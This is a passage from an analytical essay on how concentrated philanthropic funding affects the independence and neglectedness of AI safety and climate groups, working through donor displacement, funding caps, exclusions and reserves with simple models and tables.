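Some critics think these ties affect grants. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. She has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", Transformer reports. The refusal is consistent with her explanation, but an adviser who thought the campaign would fail would also have turned it down, even if its donors owned no shares.

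Tuna's stated views are some evidence against the accusation. She says that competition pushes companies to develop AI quickly, and that managing the risks will take coordination across companies and countries. She and Moskovitz also fund policy advocacy and lobbying, often to influence Anthropic and OpenAI. But someone can favour regulation and still be reluctant to fund a campaign against a particular company. The public evidence doesn't show whether the stake or the friendships have ever changed a grant.

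Transformer itself depends mainly on money from Coefficient Giving. It disclosed this in the article that reported Elmore's accusation, and also disclosed that Longview Philanthropy had donated to its publisher. The article shows that a grantee can publish a serious accusation against its main funder, but readers can't know which stories a publication in that position decides not to pursue.

### Evaluators and gifts from AI company staff

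Conflicts of interest matter most for evaluators, the groups that test AI models or check companies' safety claims. Many refuse some kinds of money for this reason. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations as of 2025, though it accepted free model access and computing credits.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy to recommend that leading AI companies have independent bodies review their claims, and to require that those reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic.

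Neither rule covers gifts from the company's employees. Karnofsky, who led work on the revised policy, pointed out that Anthropic's staff "could be a major source of donations" for groups that might review the company. An evaluator could therefore refuse all company money and still depend on people whose wealth is in the company's shares. Transformer quoted a commenter on an effective altruism forum who predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

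The Astralis Foundation avoids conflicts of interest by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. An evaluator that did the same might lose access to much of the field's new money, including gifts from employees who want tougher scrutiny of their employer. A less strict rule would allow employees' gifts only in cash, and only up to a small share of the evaluator's budget. If the evaluator accepted Anthropic shares instead, it would have a financial interest in the company until it sold them.

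### Why policy groups care who pays

Coefficient Giving argues that the source of money matters more in policy work than in other causes. A malaria charity can buy the same number of bed nets with a dollar from anyone, but the people a policy group has to persuade may judge it by who funds it. Coefficient Giving says that right-of-centre groups do better with funders who are recognisably right of centre, and that groups working on European policy do better with European funders.

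A simple calculation shows how extra money could leave a policy group worse off. Suppose its influence equals its budget multiplied by its credibility. A new donor who raises the budget by 50 per cent makes the group less influential if credibility falls by more than a third. For a gift that raises the budget by a fraction g, the break-even fall in credibility is:

g ÷ (1 + g)

A gift that adds 10 per cent to a group's budget is worth taking only if the group loses less than 9 per cent of its credibility by accepting it. This calculation treats credibility as a single number, but a donor who puts off one party may reassure the other.

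Coefficient Giving has an interest in making this argument because it is trying to recruit new donors. But the argument also implies that money from its own largest donor can hurt some groups, a claim it has little reason to invent. Coefficient Giving gives no measurements of how much lawmakers care about who funds a group, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The argument is also about reputation more than independence. Republicans may be more receptive to a conservative think tank funded by a single conservative donor, but that think tank has as much reason to censor itself as a group that relies on Moskovitz. Because Coefficient Giving advises other donors on their own grants, groups can name a wider range of funders. If those donors all follow the same advice, however, opponents can still describe them as one network.

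### Do many donors solve the problem?

Climate groups can more easily criticise one large donor and apply to another than AI safety groups can. But the people who asked The Guardian not to name them were afraid even though their field had many donors. Having many funders in a field doesn't help a group much if only a few are interested in its kind of work. SBTi lists 11 past funders, but only Amazon and the Earth Fund gave core funding, which covers everyday running costs. The other nine, including the Hewlett Foundation and Bloomberg Philanthropies, paid only for particular projects.

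Donors can also share an opinion, and a group that disagrees with several of its funders gains little from having a choice between them. The Earth Fund and CIFF co-hosted the London meeting, although CIFF told Bloomberg that any flexibility on offsets should depend on the science.

Having many donors helps even less against political attacks, such as the article against CIFF's founder or Trump's threats to non-profits' tax exemptions, because opponents can treat the donors as a bloc. They can attack a group over a single unpopular funder. If each donor has a 10 per cent chance of being unpopular with a given audience, a group with ten donors has a 65 per cent chance of having at least one unpopular donor.

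An attack on Moskovitz or Coefficient Giving affects most AI safety groups at once, while an attack on CIFF directly affects only the climate groups it funds. Climate groups are better protected as long as their audience distinguishes between donors. If the audience distrusts all rich environmentalists equally, climate groups' main advantage is that climate work loses a smaller share of its funding when one donor is scared off.

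### Safeguards and their limits

Many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees favour a cap on the share of a group's funding that comes from any one donor. A cap makes it easier for the group to survive a donor's departure, and it also affects how much a new donor's gift is worth. But it may not prevent suspicions of donor control. The Earth Fund may well have supplied less than half of SBTi's budget, and people still suspected it of controlling the board. A group can also stay within the cap while depending on several donors who follow the same adviser.

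Disclosure lets readers judge for themselves. SBTi names its funders and says whether each gave core or project money, but not how much, so readers can't work out any one donor's share. Even full disclosure doesn't reduce the dependence, and opponents can use the information in an attack.

Unrestricted grants that run for several years let a group set its own priorities and disagree with its donor without immediately losing the money for salaries. The Earth Fund's grant to SBTi was one such grant. This protection weakens as the grant nears its end and the group has to think about renewal. A group with three equal donors can reduce the pressure by having their three-year grants end in different years, so that only a third of the money is up for renewal at a time.

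Reserves also give a group time to adjust if it loses a donor. SBTi aims to hold enough to cover three months' costs. At the end of 2024 it had $14 million in free reserves, more than it had spent since becoming a charity, though its founding partners had still been paying some of its costs.

An endowment, a fund whose investment returns pay a group's costs, offers the most independence but is by far the most expensive safeguard. At a payout of 4 per cent a year, SBTi would need a $320 million endowment to cover the $12.8 million it spent in its first accounting period. The endowment would be nearly 18 times the size of the Earth Fund's grant. Few donors would commit that much to one group, and a group that doesn't need donors can keep doing work that is no longer useful.

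Rules about who makes decisions cost much less. SBTi's procedure requires research, a public consultation and approval by its technical council before the board can adopt a standard. In April 2024 staff could point to those steps when they objected, and within three days the board promised to follow them. Such rules can't stop a donor from lobbying, but they give staff and outsiders a chance to see a change coming and oppose it.

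## Does concentration make a cause more or less neglected than its total suggests?

A group that wants independence from its main donor often prefers a dollar from someone else to another dollar from that donor. People usually judge how neglected a cause is by its total funding, which counts the two dollars equally.

### From a small total to a valuable dollar

Cari Tuna chooses causes by asking how many people a problem affects, how many others are working on it, and whether philanthropy could make real progress, Forbes India reports. Funders often answer the question about neglectedness by looking at a field's total funding. Their reasoning has four premises:

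1. The field has little money for the size of its problem.
2. Funders pay for the best projects first, so a field with little money still has good projects left.
3. Any donor can pay for any of those projects.
4. An extra dollar from any donor raises the field's total by a dollar.

If all four hold, an extra dollar does a lot of good. How much depends on how quickly the good projects run out. If the good a field does grows with the logarithm of its funding, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total. An extra dollar then does 20 times as much good in a field with a twentieth of the money, if the two problems are equally large and tractable. If the value is instead inversely proportional to the square root of the total, the extra dollar does about 4.5 times as much good.

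The third and fourth premises assume that it doesn't matter who gives. That is nearly true when a donor is one of thousands, but it can be badly wrong when one donor supplies most of the money, because that donor may respond to other people's gifts and may refuse to fund some projects. The first premise is similarly weak because it treats this year's spending as all the money available.

### How the main donor responds

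Suppose a field has one main donor. Write m for the value per dollar of that donor's marginal grant, the least valuable one it still makes, and v for the value per dollar of a group that an outside donor wants to support. When the outsider gives the group a dollar, the main donor changes its own gift to the group by k dollars. The group gains 1 + k dollars in all, and the main donor has k dollars less for its marginal grants. The outside dollar is therefore worth:

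(1 + k)v − km = v + k(v − m)

If the main donor would have funded the group anyway, it cuts its own gift by a dollar for each dollar an outside donor gives, so k is −1 and the outside dollar is worth m. Grantmakers often call this displacement "funging". The group is no better off, and the outside dollar in effect adds a dollar to the main donor's marginal grants.

If the main donor will never fund the group, k is 0 and the dollar is worth v, whatever m is.

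If the group refuses to take more than half of its money from one donor, each outside dollar can let the main donor give one more. Then k is 1 and the outside dollar is worth 2v − m. For a group that is 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant, that is 2m.

| Main donor's response | k | v = 0.8m | v = 1.5m | v = 3m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a dollar less | −1 | m | m | m |
| Gives 50 cents less | −0.5 | 0.9m | 1.25m | 2m |
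| Does nothing | 0 | 0.8m | 1.5m | 3m |
| Gives a dollar more | 1 | 0.6m | 2m | 5m |

A gift to the same excellent group can be worth anything from m to 5m. When a group is worse than the marginal grant, unlocking the main donor's money for it does harm by taking money from better projects.

Outsiders can rarely tell which row applies. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a commenter who has advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund named five groups, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million. He asked why they still had funding gaps if Coefficient Giving had money to spare. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving listed reasons why a good group might be short of money but didn't discuss those five.

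Some groups want a wider range of donors, and money from outside Coefficient Giving is scarcer, which fits the bottom row. Others could use more money well, but not well enough to meet the bar, so v is below m. Others are waiting for staff to review them, and a gift to one of these may replace a later grant from Coefficient Giving, though the group gets the money sooner. Sometimes a large new grant that isn't yet public has already closed the gap.

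### When the main donor steps back

When a gift replaces money the main donor would have given, its effect depends on how that donor uses the savings. Coefficient Giving tries to make the last dollar in each of its funds do about the same amount of good, within causes and sometimes across them. A gift to an AI safety group could therefore free up money for farm animal welfare. If the main donor keeps a separate AI budget, the savings stay in the field.

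The money may also remain unspent for a time. Muehlhauser writes that when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have granted usually go unspent for another year. If delaying AI safety work by a year reduces its value by 20 per cent, a displaced gift is worth 0.8m.

Displacement also gives donors a reason to hide their plans. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. Whoever learns of the other's plan can spend the money elsewhere, so each waits for the other. GiveWell's preferred solution is for both to be honest and pay half.

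GiveWell advised Good Ventures, which was then giving GiveWell's top charities slightly more than all individual donors combined. If Good Ventures had waited until the end of December and topped up each charity to a target, individuals' choices between those charities would have made no difference. So it announced its grants before the main giving season began.

GiveWell once compromised with another donor over funding for SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI could use $6.3 million, while the other donor planned to give $1 million and wanted SCI's total to be as high as $8.3 million. SCI would have ended up with $6.3 million if GiveWell had adjusted fully for the gift, and $7.3 million if GiveWell hadn't known about it. GiveWell chose the midpoint, $6.8 million, so the donor's $1 million raised SCI's income by $500,000, which corresponds to a k of −0.5 in the formula.

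GiveWell later adopted "splitting", in which the large donor pays a fixed share of a funding gap and leaves the rest for others. Open Philanthropy (2016) consulted the economist S. Nageeb Ali, who hadn't come across the idea before but thought it defensible. Splitting doesn't require the large donor to talk to every small one, and it doesn't discourage small donors from giving. Ali was less sure about matching small donors' gifts, partly because matching usually doesn't let them choose the charity.

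People disagreed about Good Ventures' fair share. Hoffman, in *GiveWell*, reports that the organisation put it at 50 per cent of its top charities' needs. He argues that splitting makes sense only on very pessimistic assumptions about how well donors can cooperate. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* puts the fair share above 80 per cent, because Good Ventures was so much richer than the other donors.

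Splitting can also bring displacement back in later years. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out that an unfilled gap may carry over to the next year. Suppose the main donor pays half of the remaining gap each year, and all the rest carries over. An extra dollar from another donor makes next year's gap a dollar smaller, so the main donor gives 50 cents less that year, 25 cents less the year after, and so on, eventually saving the whole dollar. If only half of the unfilled gap carries over each year, the main donor saves about 33 cents.

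Good Ventures fully funded charities it considered much better than the way it would spend its last dollar, and shared the costs of some that were closer to that standard. Outside donors who choose the most obviously excellent groups may therefore be the most likely to displace its money.

### When the main donor won't pay

Exclusions can leave part of a field short of money even when the total is large. Suppose a main donor supplies a share s of the money and won't fund certain areas, which would receive a share e if all the money went where it did most good. With logarithmic returns, the value of an extra dollar in any area is proportional to the share it should get divided by the share it does get. If all the other donors' money goes to the excluded areas, an extra dollar there does this many times as much good as one elsewhere:

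[e ÷ (1 − s)] ÷ [(1 − e) ÷ s]

When this ratio is below 1, the other donors have more than enough money for the excluded areas. They can spend some of it elsewhere, which brings the ratio back to 1.

| Share of money that avoids the area | Area should get 10% | Area should get 30% | Area should get 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 75% | 1 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 8.1 | 19 |

In this model, exclusions do no harm as long as the other donors can cover everything the main donor leaves out. Moskovitz and Tuna are expected to provide 56 per cent of AI safety giving in 2026, so their refusal to fund an area would make it especially neglected only if it deserved more than 44 per cent of the field's money. The real threshold is lower because other donors also support groups that Good Ventures funds.

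The only estimate of the actual ratio comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund adviser who guessed in late 2024 that groups in the dropped areas had access to about a quarter of the field's money. He thought those groups faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as others did. If 75 per cent of the money was unavailable to them and they received all the rest, the model gives those ratios when the dropped areas deserve between a third and a half of the field's money. If they received only half of the rest, it gives the same ratios when those areas deserve 18 to 30 per cent. His estimate is therefore plausible, but it rests on his experience of one grant round.

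The reason for an exclusion matters as much as its size. A main donor that turns down a group because it fears publicity, or because the work is outside its scope, may leave an excellent project unfunded. If it turns the group down after careful study, v is probably below m, and an outside donor then gains from the exclusion only if its judgment is better than the main donor's.

In campaign finance, the number of willing donors can matter more than a field's total because the law restricts who can give and how much. American foundations can't contribute to political campaigns, and *We need unhobbled donors* puts the limit for an individual at $7,000. A candidate who wants $700,000 in direct contributions therefore needs at least 100 donors, however rich they are. Lobbying groups face a milder version of the problem because gifts to them aren't tax-deductible. Even where donors are scarce,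 v may still be low, since a campaign can also turn politicians against a cause.

### When a group limits its main donor's share

When a group caps the share of its funding that can come from any one donor, a gift from another funder can draw in more of a large donor's money instead of displacing it. Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees' caps work as implicit matches, in which a dollar from another funder unlocks about a dollar from Good Ventures. It has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage groups to find more donors.

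If c is the highest share of its budget that a group will take from its main donor, each outside dollar lets the group accept another c ÷ (1 − c) dollars from that donor. This is 50 cents with a cap of one-third, a dollar with a cap of half, and four dollars with a cap of 80 per cent. A higher cap therefore lets the group accept more per outside dollar, but it limits the group less often.

The match applies only while the cap limits the group's funding. Suppose a group wants to spend $10 million a year, gets $2 million from small donors and accepts no more than half its funding from Good Ventures. It can take only $2 million from Good Ventures, for a total of $4 million. Each new outside dollar adds two dollars to the total until outsiders are giving $5 million. The group then has its full $10 million, and further gifts replace Good Ventures' money.

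The Survival and Flourishing Fund adviser wrote that AI safety groups often got 80 per cent of their money from one donor. At that share, a group with a $10 million budget and no plans to grow would get $8 million from Good Ventures and $2 million from others. If new donors gave it $3 million to reach an even split, Good Ventures would give $3 million less. The group's budget would stay the same but it would be more independent, so the new money would be worth m per dollar plus whatever the added independence was worth.

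Implicit matches seem to be becoming less common, judging by the figures for the whole field. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave more than twice as much as all other funders together. If every group had capped Coefficient Giving's share of its funding at half, most of Coefficient Giving's money would have been unusable. In 2026 the other funders expect to give nearly as much as Coefficient Giving. But the money isn't spread evenly, and very large grants can make caps matter again. To accept a $70 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a group with that cap would have to raise another $70 million elsewhere.

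Small donors can also attract money from large funders by finding new groups. A large funder with few staff can easily miss a project that needs less than $250,000. If an outsider gives a new group $100,000 and Good Ventures later adds $1 million that it would never otherwise have given, k is 10. At v = 1.5m, each of the outsider's dollars is worth 6.5m. This is the best case, because Good Ventures may well have found a promising group anyway.

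### The claim of two to five times

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving claimed that it could typically offer outside donors AI safety grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones. If Good Ventures doesn't change its own giving in response to an outside gift, the groups funded must be 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as its marginal grants for the claim to hold. If it matches the gift one-to-one with money it would otherwise have spent on marginal grants, the groups need to be only 1.5 to 3 times as cost-effective.

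The multiple does not compare outside donations with Good Ventures' typical grants. Coefficient Giving says many of its best grants across all its causes were far above its bar. If half of Good Ventures' AI money were worth 4m per dollar and half were worth m, the average would be 2.5m, which is within the range quoted to outside donors.

Coefficient Giving offers four reasons for the multiple. Three concern who gives: some good projects are outside Good Ventures' scope, some groups need other donors, and other donors may notice what Coefficient Giving has missed. The fourth is that the whole field has too little money for the size of the risks. That may be true, but a shortage across the field raises the value of every donor's dollar, so it can't explain why an outsider's dollar should do more than Good Ventures' own.

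Coefficient Giving hasn't published the calculation behind the range, and it is seeking donors to advise. But the claim is unflattering to its largest partner's marginal grants. The outside adviser's 2024 estimate for excluded groups, 1.5 to 3 times, overlaps with the range. However, he was judging similar groups with similar information, so the overlap is weak confirmation.

Coefficient Giving hasn't revised the figure in its 2026 announcements about AI safety, although its budget has grown enormously. Jack Lewars still quotes the figure in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* to support his case for a second large funder. He tells readers to discount his argument because he advises donors and runs a fund.

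The multiple has probably changed since 2025, but it isn't obvious in which direction. As Good Ventures spends more, m should fall, which raises the multiple for groups it won't fund. As other donors spend more, they fund those groups' best remaining projects, so v falls too. Other funders' total is set to grow 5.4-fold in 2026, and Coefficient Giving's 2.4-fold. With logarithmic returns and no new opportunities, v would fall 2.2 times as much as m, and a multiple of 2 to 5 would become 0.9 to 2.3.

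However, new opportunities have appeared, and much of the new money may go to the same groups that Good Ventures supports. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million, so good judgement may now be scarcer than money. If it is, an outsider may contribute more by finding and vetting a group than by funding it.

### Money waiting to be spent

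A field's yearly spending is a poor measure of neglectedness when its main donor has large reserves. Coefficient Giving expects about half of its 2026 grants to go to AI. If Moskovitz and Tuna also gave half of the $21 billion they had in late 2025 to AI, spread evenly over ten years, that would come to $1.05 billion a year, before any investment returns.

If Coefficient Giving had given AI safety $1.05 billion in 2025 instead of $409 million, the field's total for the year would have been about $1.2 billion instead of $566 million. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar would be worth less than half as much at the higher total.

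A donor's unspent money can lower the value of a gift today because a patient donor spreads its spending over time. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes an example from global health. Coefficient Giving came to expect much more money in later years, from Good Ventures and others, so it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion to fund cheap ways of saving lives before other donors arrived.

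Coefficient Giving also halved its bar for global health. Each dollar now has to do as much good as giving $1,000, rather than $2,000, to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For health programmes, that means saving a year of healthy life for $100. Coefficient Giving hasn't announced a similar cut for AI safety. If it had halved that bar too, a group that did twice as much good per dollar as the old bar required would be at four times the new bar without doing any more good.

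How other donors should respond may depend on how much they give. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* advises people who give thousands to carry on as before. It suggests that people who give millions build up other organisations that could use the coming money, though its author runs a fund that might benefit from this.

The surge in AI safety spending has already removed much of this problem. Coefficient Giving plans to give close to the yearly amount calculated above in 2026, so the 2026 total is a better guide to the money available than the 2025 total was. But the reserves are still growing. Coefficient Giving reported in December 2025 that Good Ventures' available assets had risen by roughly 50 per cent in two years.

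Reserves that nobody gives away shouldn't count. Bridgespan (2026) describes "slow philanthropy", in which the very rich give far less than they say they intend to. *What if the third wave is a puddle* warns that charities and advisers may be preparing for AI fortunes that never reach them. Coefficient Giving says it is quite possible that the future funding it is counting on won't arrive.

There may also be too few projects ready for the money, a question Coefficient Giving raises in *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026). A group that uses an early grant to hire and train people can spend later money better, so large reserves may increase the value of some gifts made now.

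A large pledge can be a poor guide to actual climate giving. In *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy*, Ackva, Sandkühler and Buxton-Walsh (2021) treated the Bezos Earth Fund's $10 billion pledge as funding for the decade and expected foundation giving to almost double in 2021. According to ClimateWorks' revised figures, giving rose by about 50% that year, and by 2025 the Earth Fund was giving much less than it had in 2021.

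If Bezos spent the rest of his pledge by 2030, his fund would give about $1.6 billion a year more than it did in 2025, an increase equal to 9 to 14 per cent of all climate mitigation giving in 2024. Even then, his reserves would change the total for climate far less than Moskovitz and Tuna's reserves changed the total for AI safety. Other climate foundations also have endowments, but many are meant to last for decades, so their yearly grants already reflect what they plan to spend.

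### Displacement and empty areas in climate

Climate donors also displace one another's money, but in amounts too small for anyone to notice easily. If ten foundations each respond to an outside dollar by giving a group 5 cents less, half of that dollar replaces their money. The savings go to ten different marginal grants, so no single donor's bar can stand in for m.

Having many donors may also make displacement less common, since a foundation that doesn't know about a gift can't react to it. But donors are then more likely to overfund an organisation by accident. Lewars notes that two grantmakers sometimes each write a large cheque to the same organisation, which then gets twice what either intended.

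In 2021, Ackva and colleagues advised donors to check whether someone else would soon have filled the same gap. They also noted that new money can pay for redundant work, such as one more group making an argument that a thousand others already make. In that case the group has more money, but v is low.

Governments can also displace philanthropy. If a country is certain to meet a legal emissions target, a campaign that cuts emissions in one industry may only make the target easier for others to reach. In that case, total emissions don't fall, however many donors the field has. AI safety grants could have the same problem if they paid for tests that companies or governments would otherwise have run.

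Climate philanthropy is large in total, but some areas receive very little money. Ackva and colleagues estimate that industry received about 2 per cent of it in 2021, even after industry's funding had doubled. The United States and Europe received about 45 per cent, though they will produce at most 15 per cent of future emissions. They therefore received at least 4.6 times as much per tonne of future emissions as the rest of the world.

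An area that gets little funding isn't always neglected. Ackva and colleagues think climate policy in America and Europe can easily have indirect effects ten times as large as its domestic ones, because it makes clean technology cheaper everywhere. That would more than offset the difference in funding. They make a stronger case for technologies such as carbon capture and advanced nuclear power, which could prove vital if renewables fall short. But they were raising money for a climate fund that specialises in overlooked work, so they had an interest in identifying such work.

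They noticed that some kinds of grant are neglected, as well as some subjects. In their experience, too many climate donors avoid risk, want quick results and pay only for specific projects. A group that needs five years of unrestricted money may find no backer among dozens of foundations, which leaves it in the same position as if a single main donor strictly excluded its work. If 95 per cent of the money avoids work that deserves 10 per cent of it, that work has 2.1 times the value of the rest, according to the table of exclusions.

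### Which way the correction runs

In 2025, concentration made AI safety more neglected than its total suggested in some ways and less neglected in others. Reserves reduced the value of Good Ventures' marginal grant to about 47 per cent of what the field's recorded total implied. An outside gift that displaced Good Ventures' money was worth only that much, so the groups Good Ventures liked best were less neglected than the total suggested.

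For a group twice as good as the marginal grant, the figure was about 94 per cent if Good Ventures wouldn't fund it and 141 per cent if a cap of half limited its funding. Capped groups were therefore more neglected than the total suggested. Excluded groups were too, if they were at least slightly more than twice as good as the marginal grant.

Suppose an outsider had a 50 per cent chance of displacing Good Ventures' money, a 25 per cent chance of finding an excluded group and a 25 per cent chance of finding a capped one. The expected value of their donation would be 82 per cent of what the total implied if those groups were twice as good as the marginal grant, and 118 per cent if they were three times as good. On these assumptions, the two effects roughly cancel for a donor who doesn't know how Good Ventures will respond, but a donor who does know can do much better.

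Both effects should weaken in 2026 if funders carry out their plans. Good Ventures is spending its reserves faster, and other donors have more money for the groups it excludes. The effects would grow again if Good Ventures' wealth rose faster than its grants, or if the new donors excluded the same groups.

In climate, the remaining Earth Fund pledge lowers the value of an extra dollar by about 8 to 12 per cent, if Bezos pays it on time and returns are logarithmic. Donors also exclude some areas, and the effect depends on whether they do so independently. Independent donors would leave few areas unfunded, and the total would be a fair guide to how neglected most of the field is. But when donors share an opinion, as the leading foundations seem to have done on nuclear power, an area can stay unfunded however large the total is.
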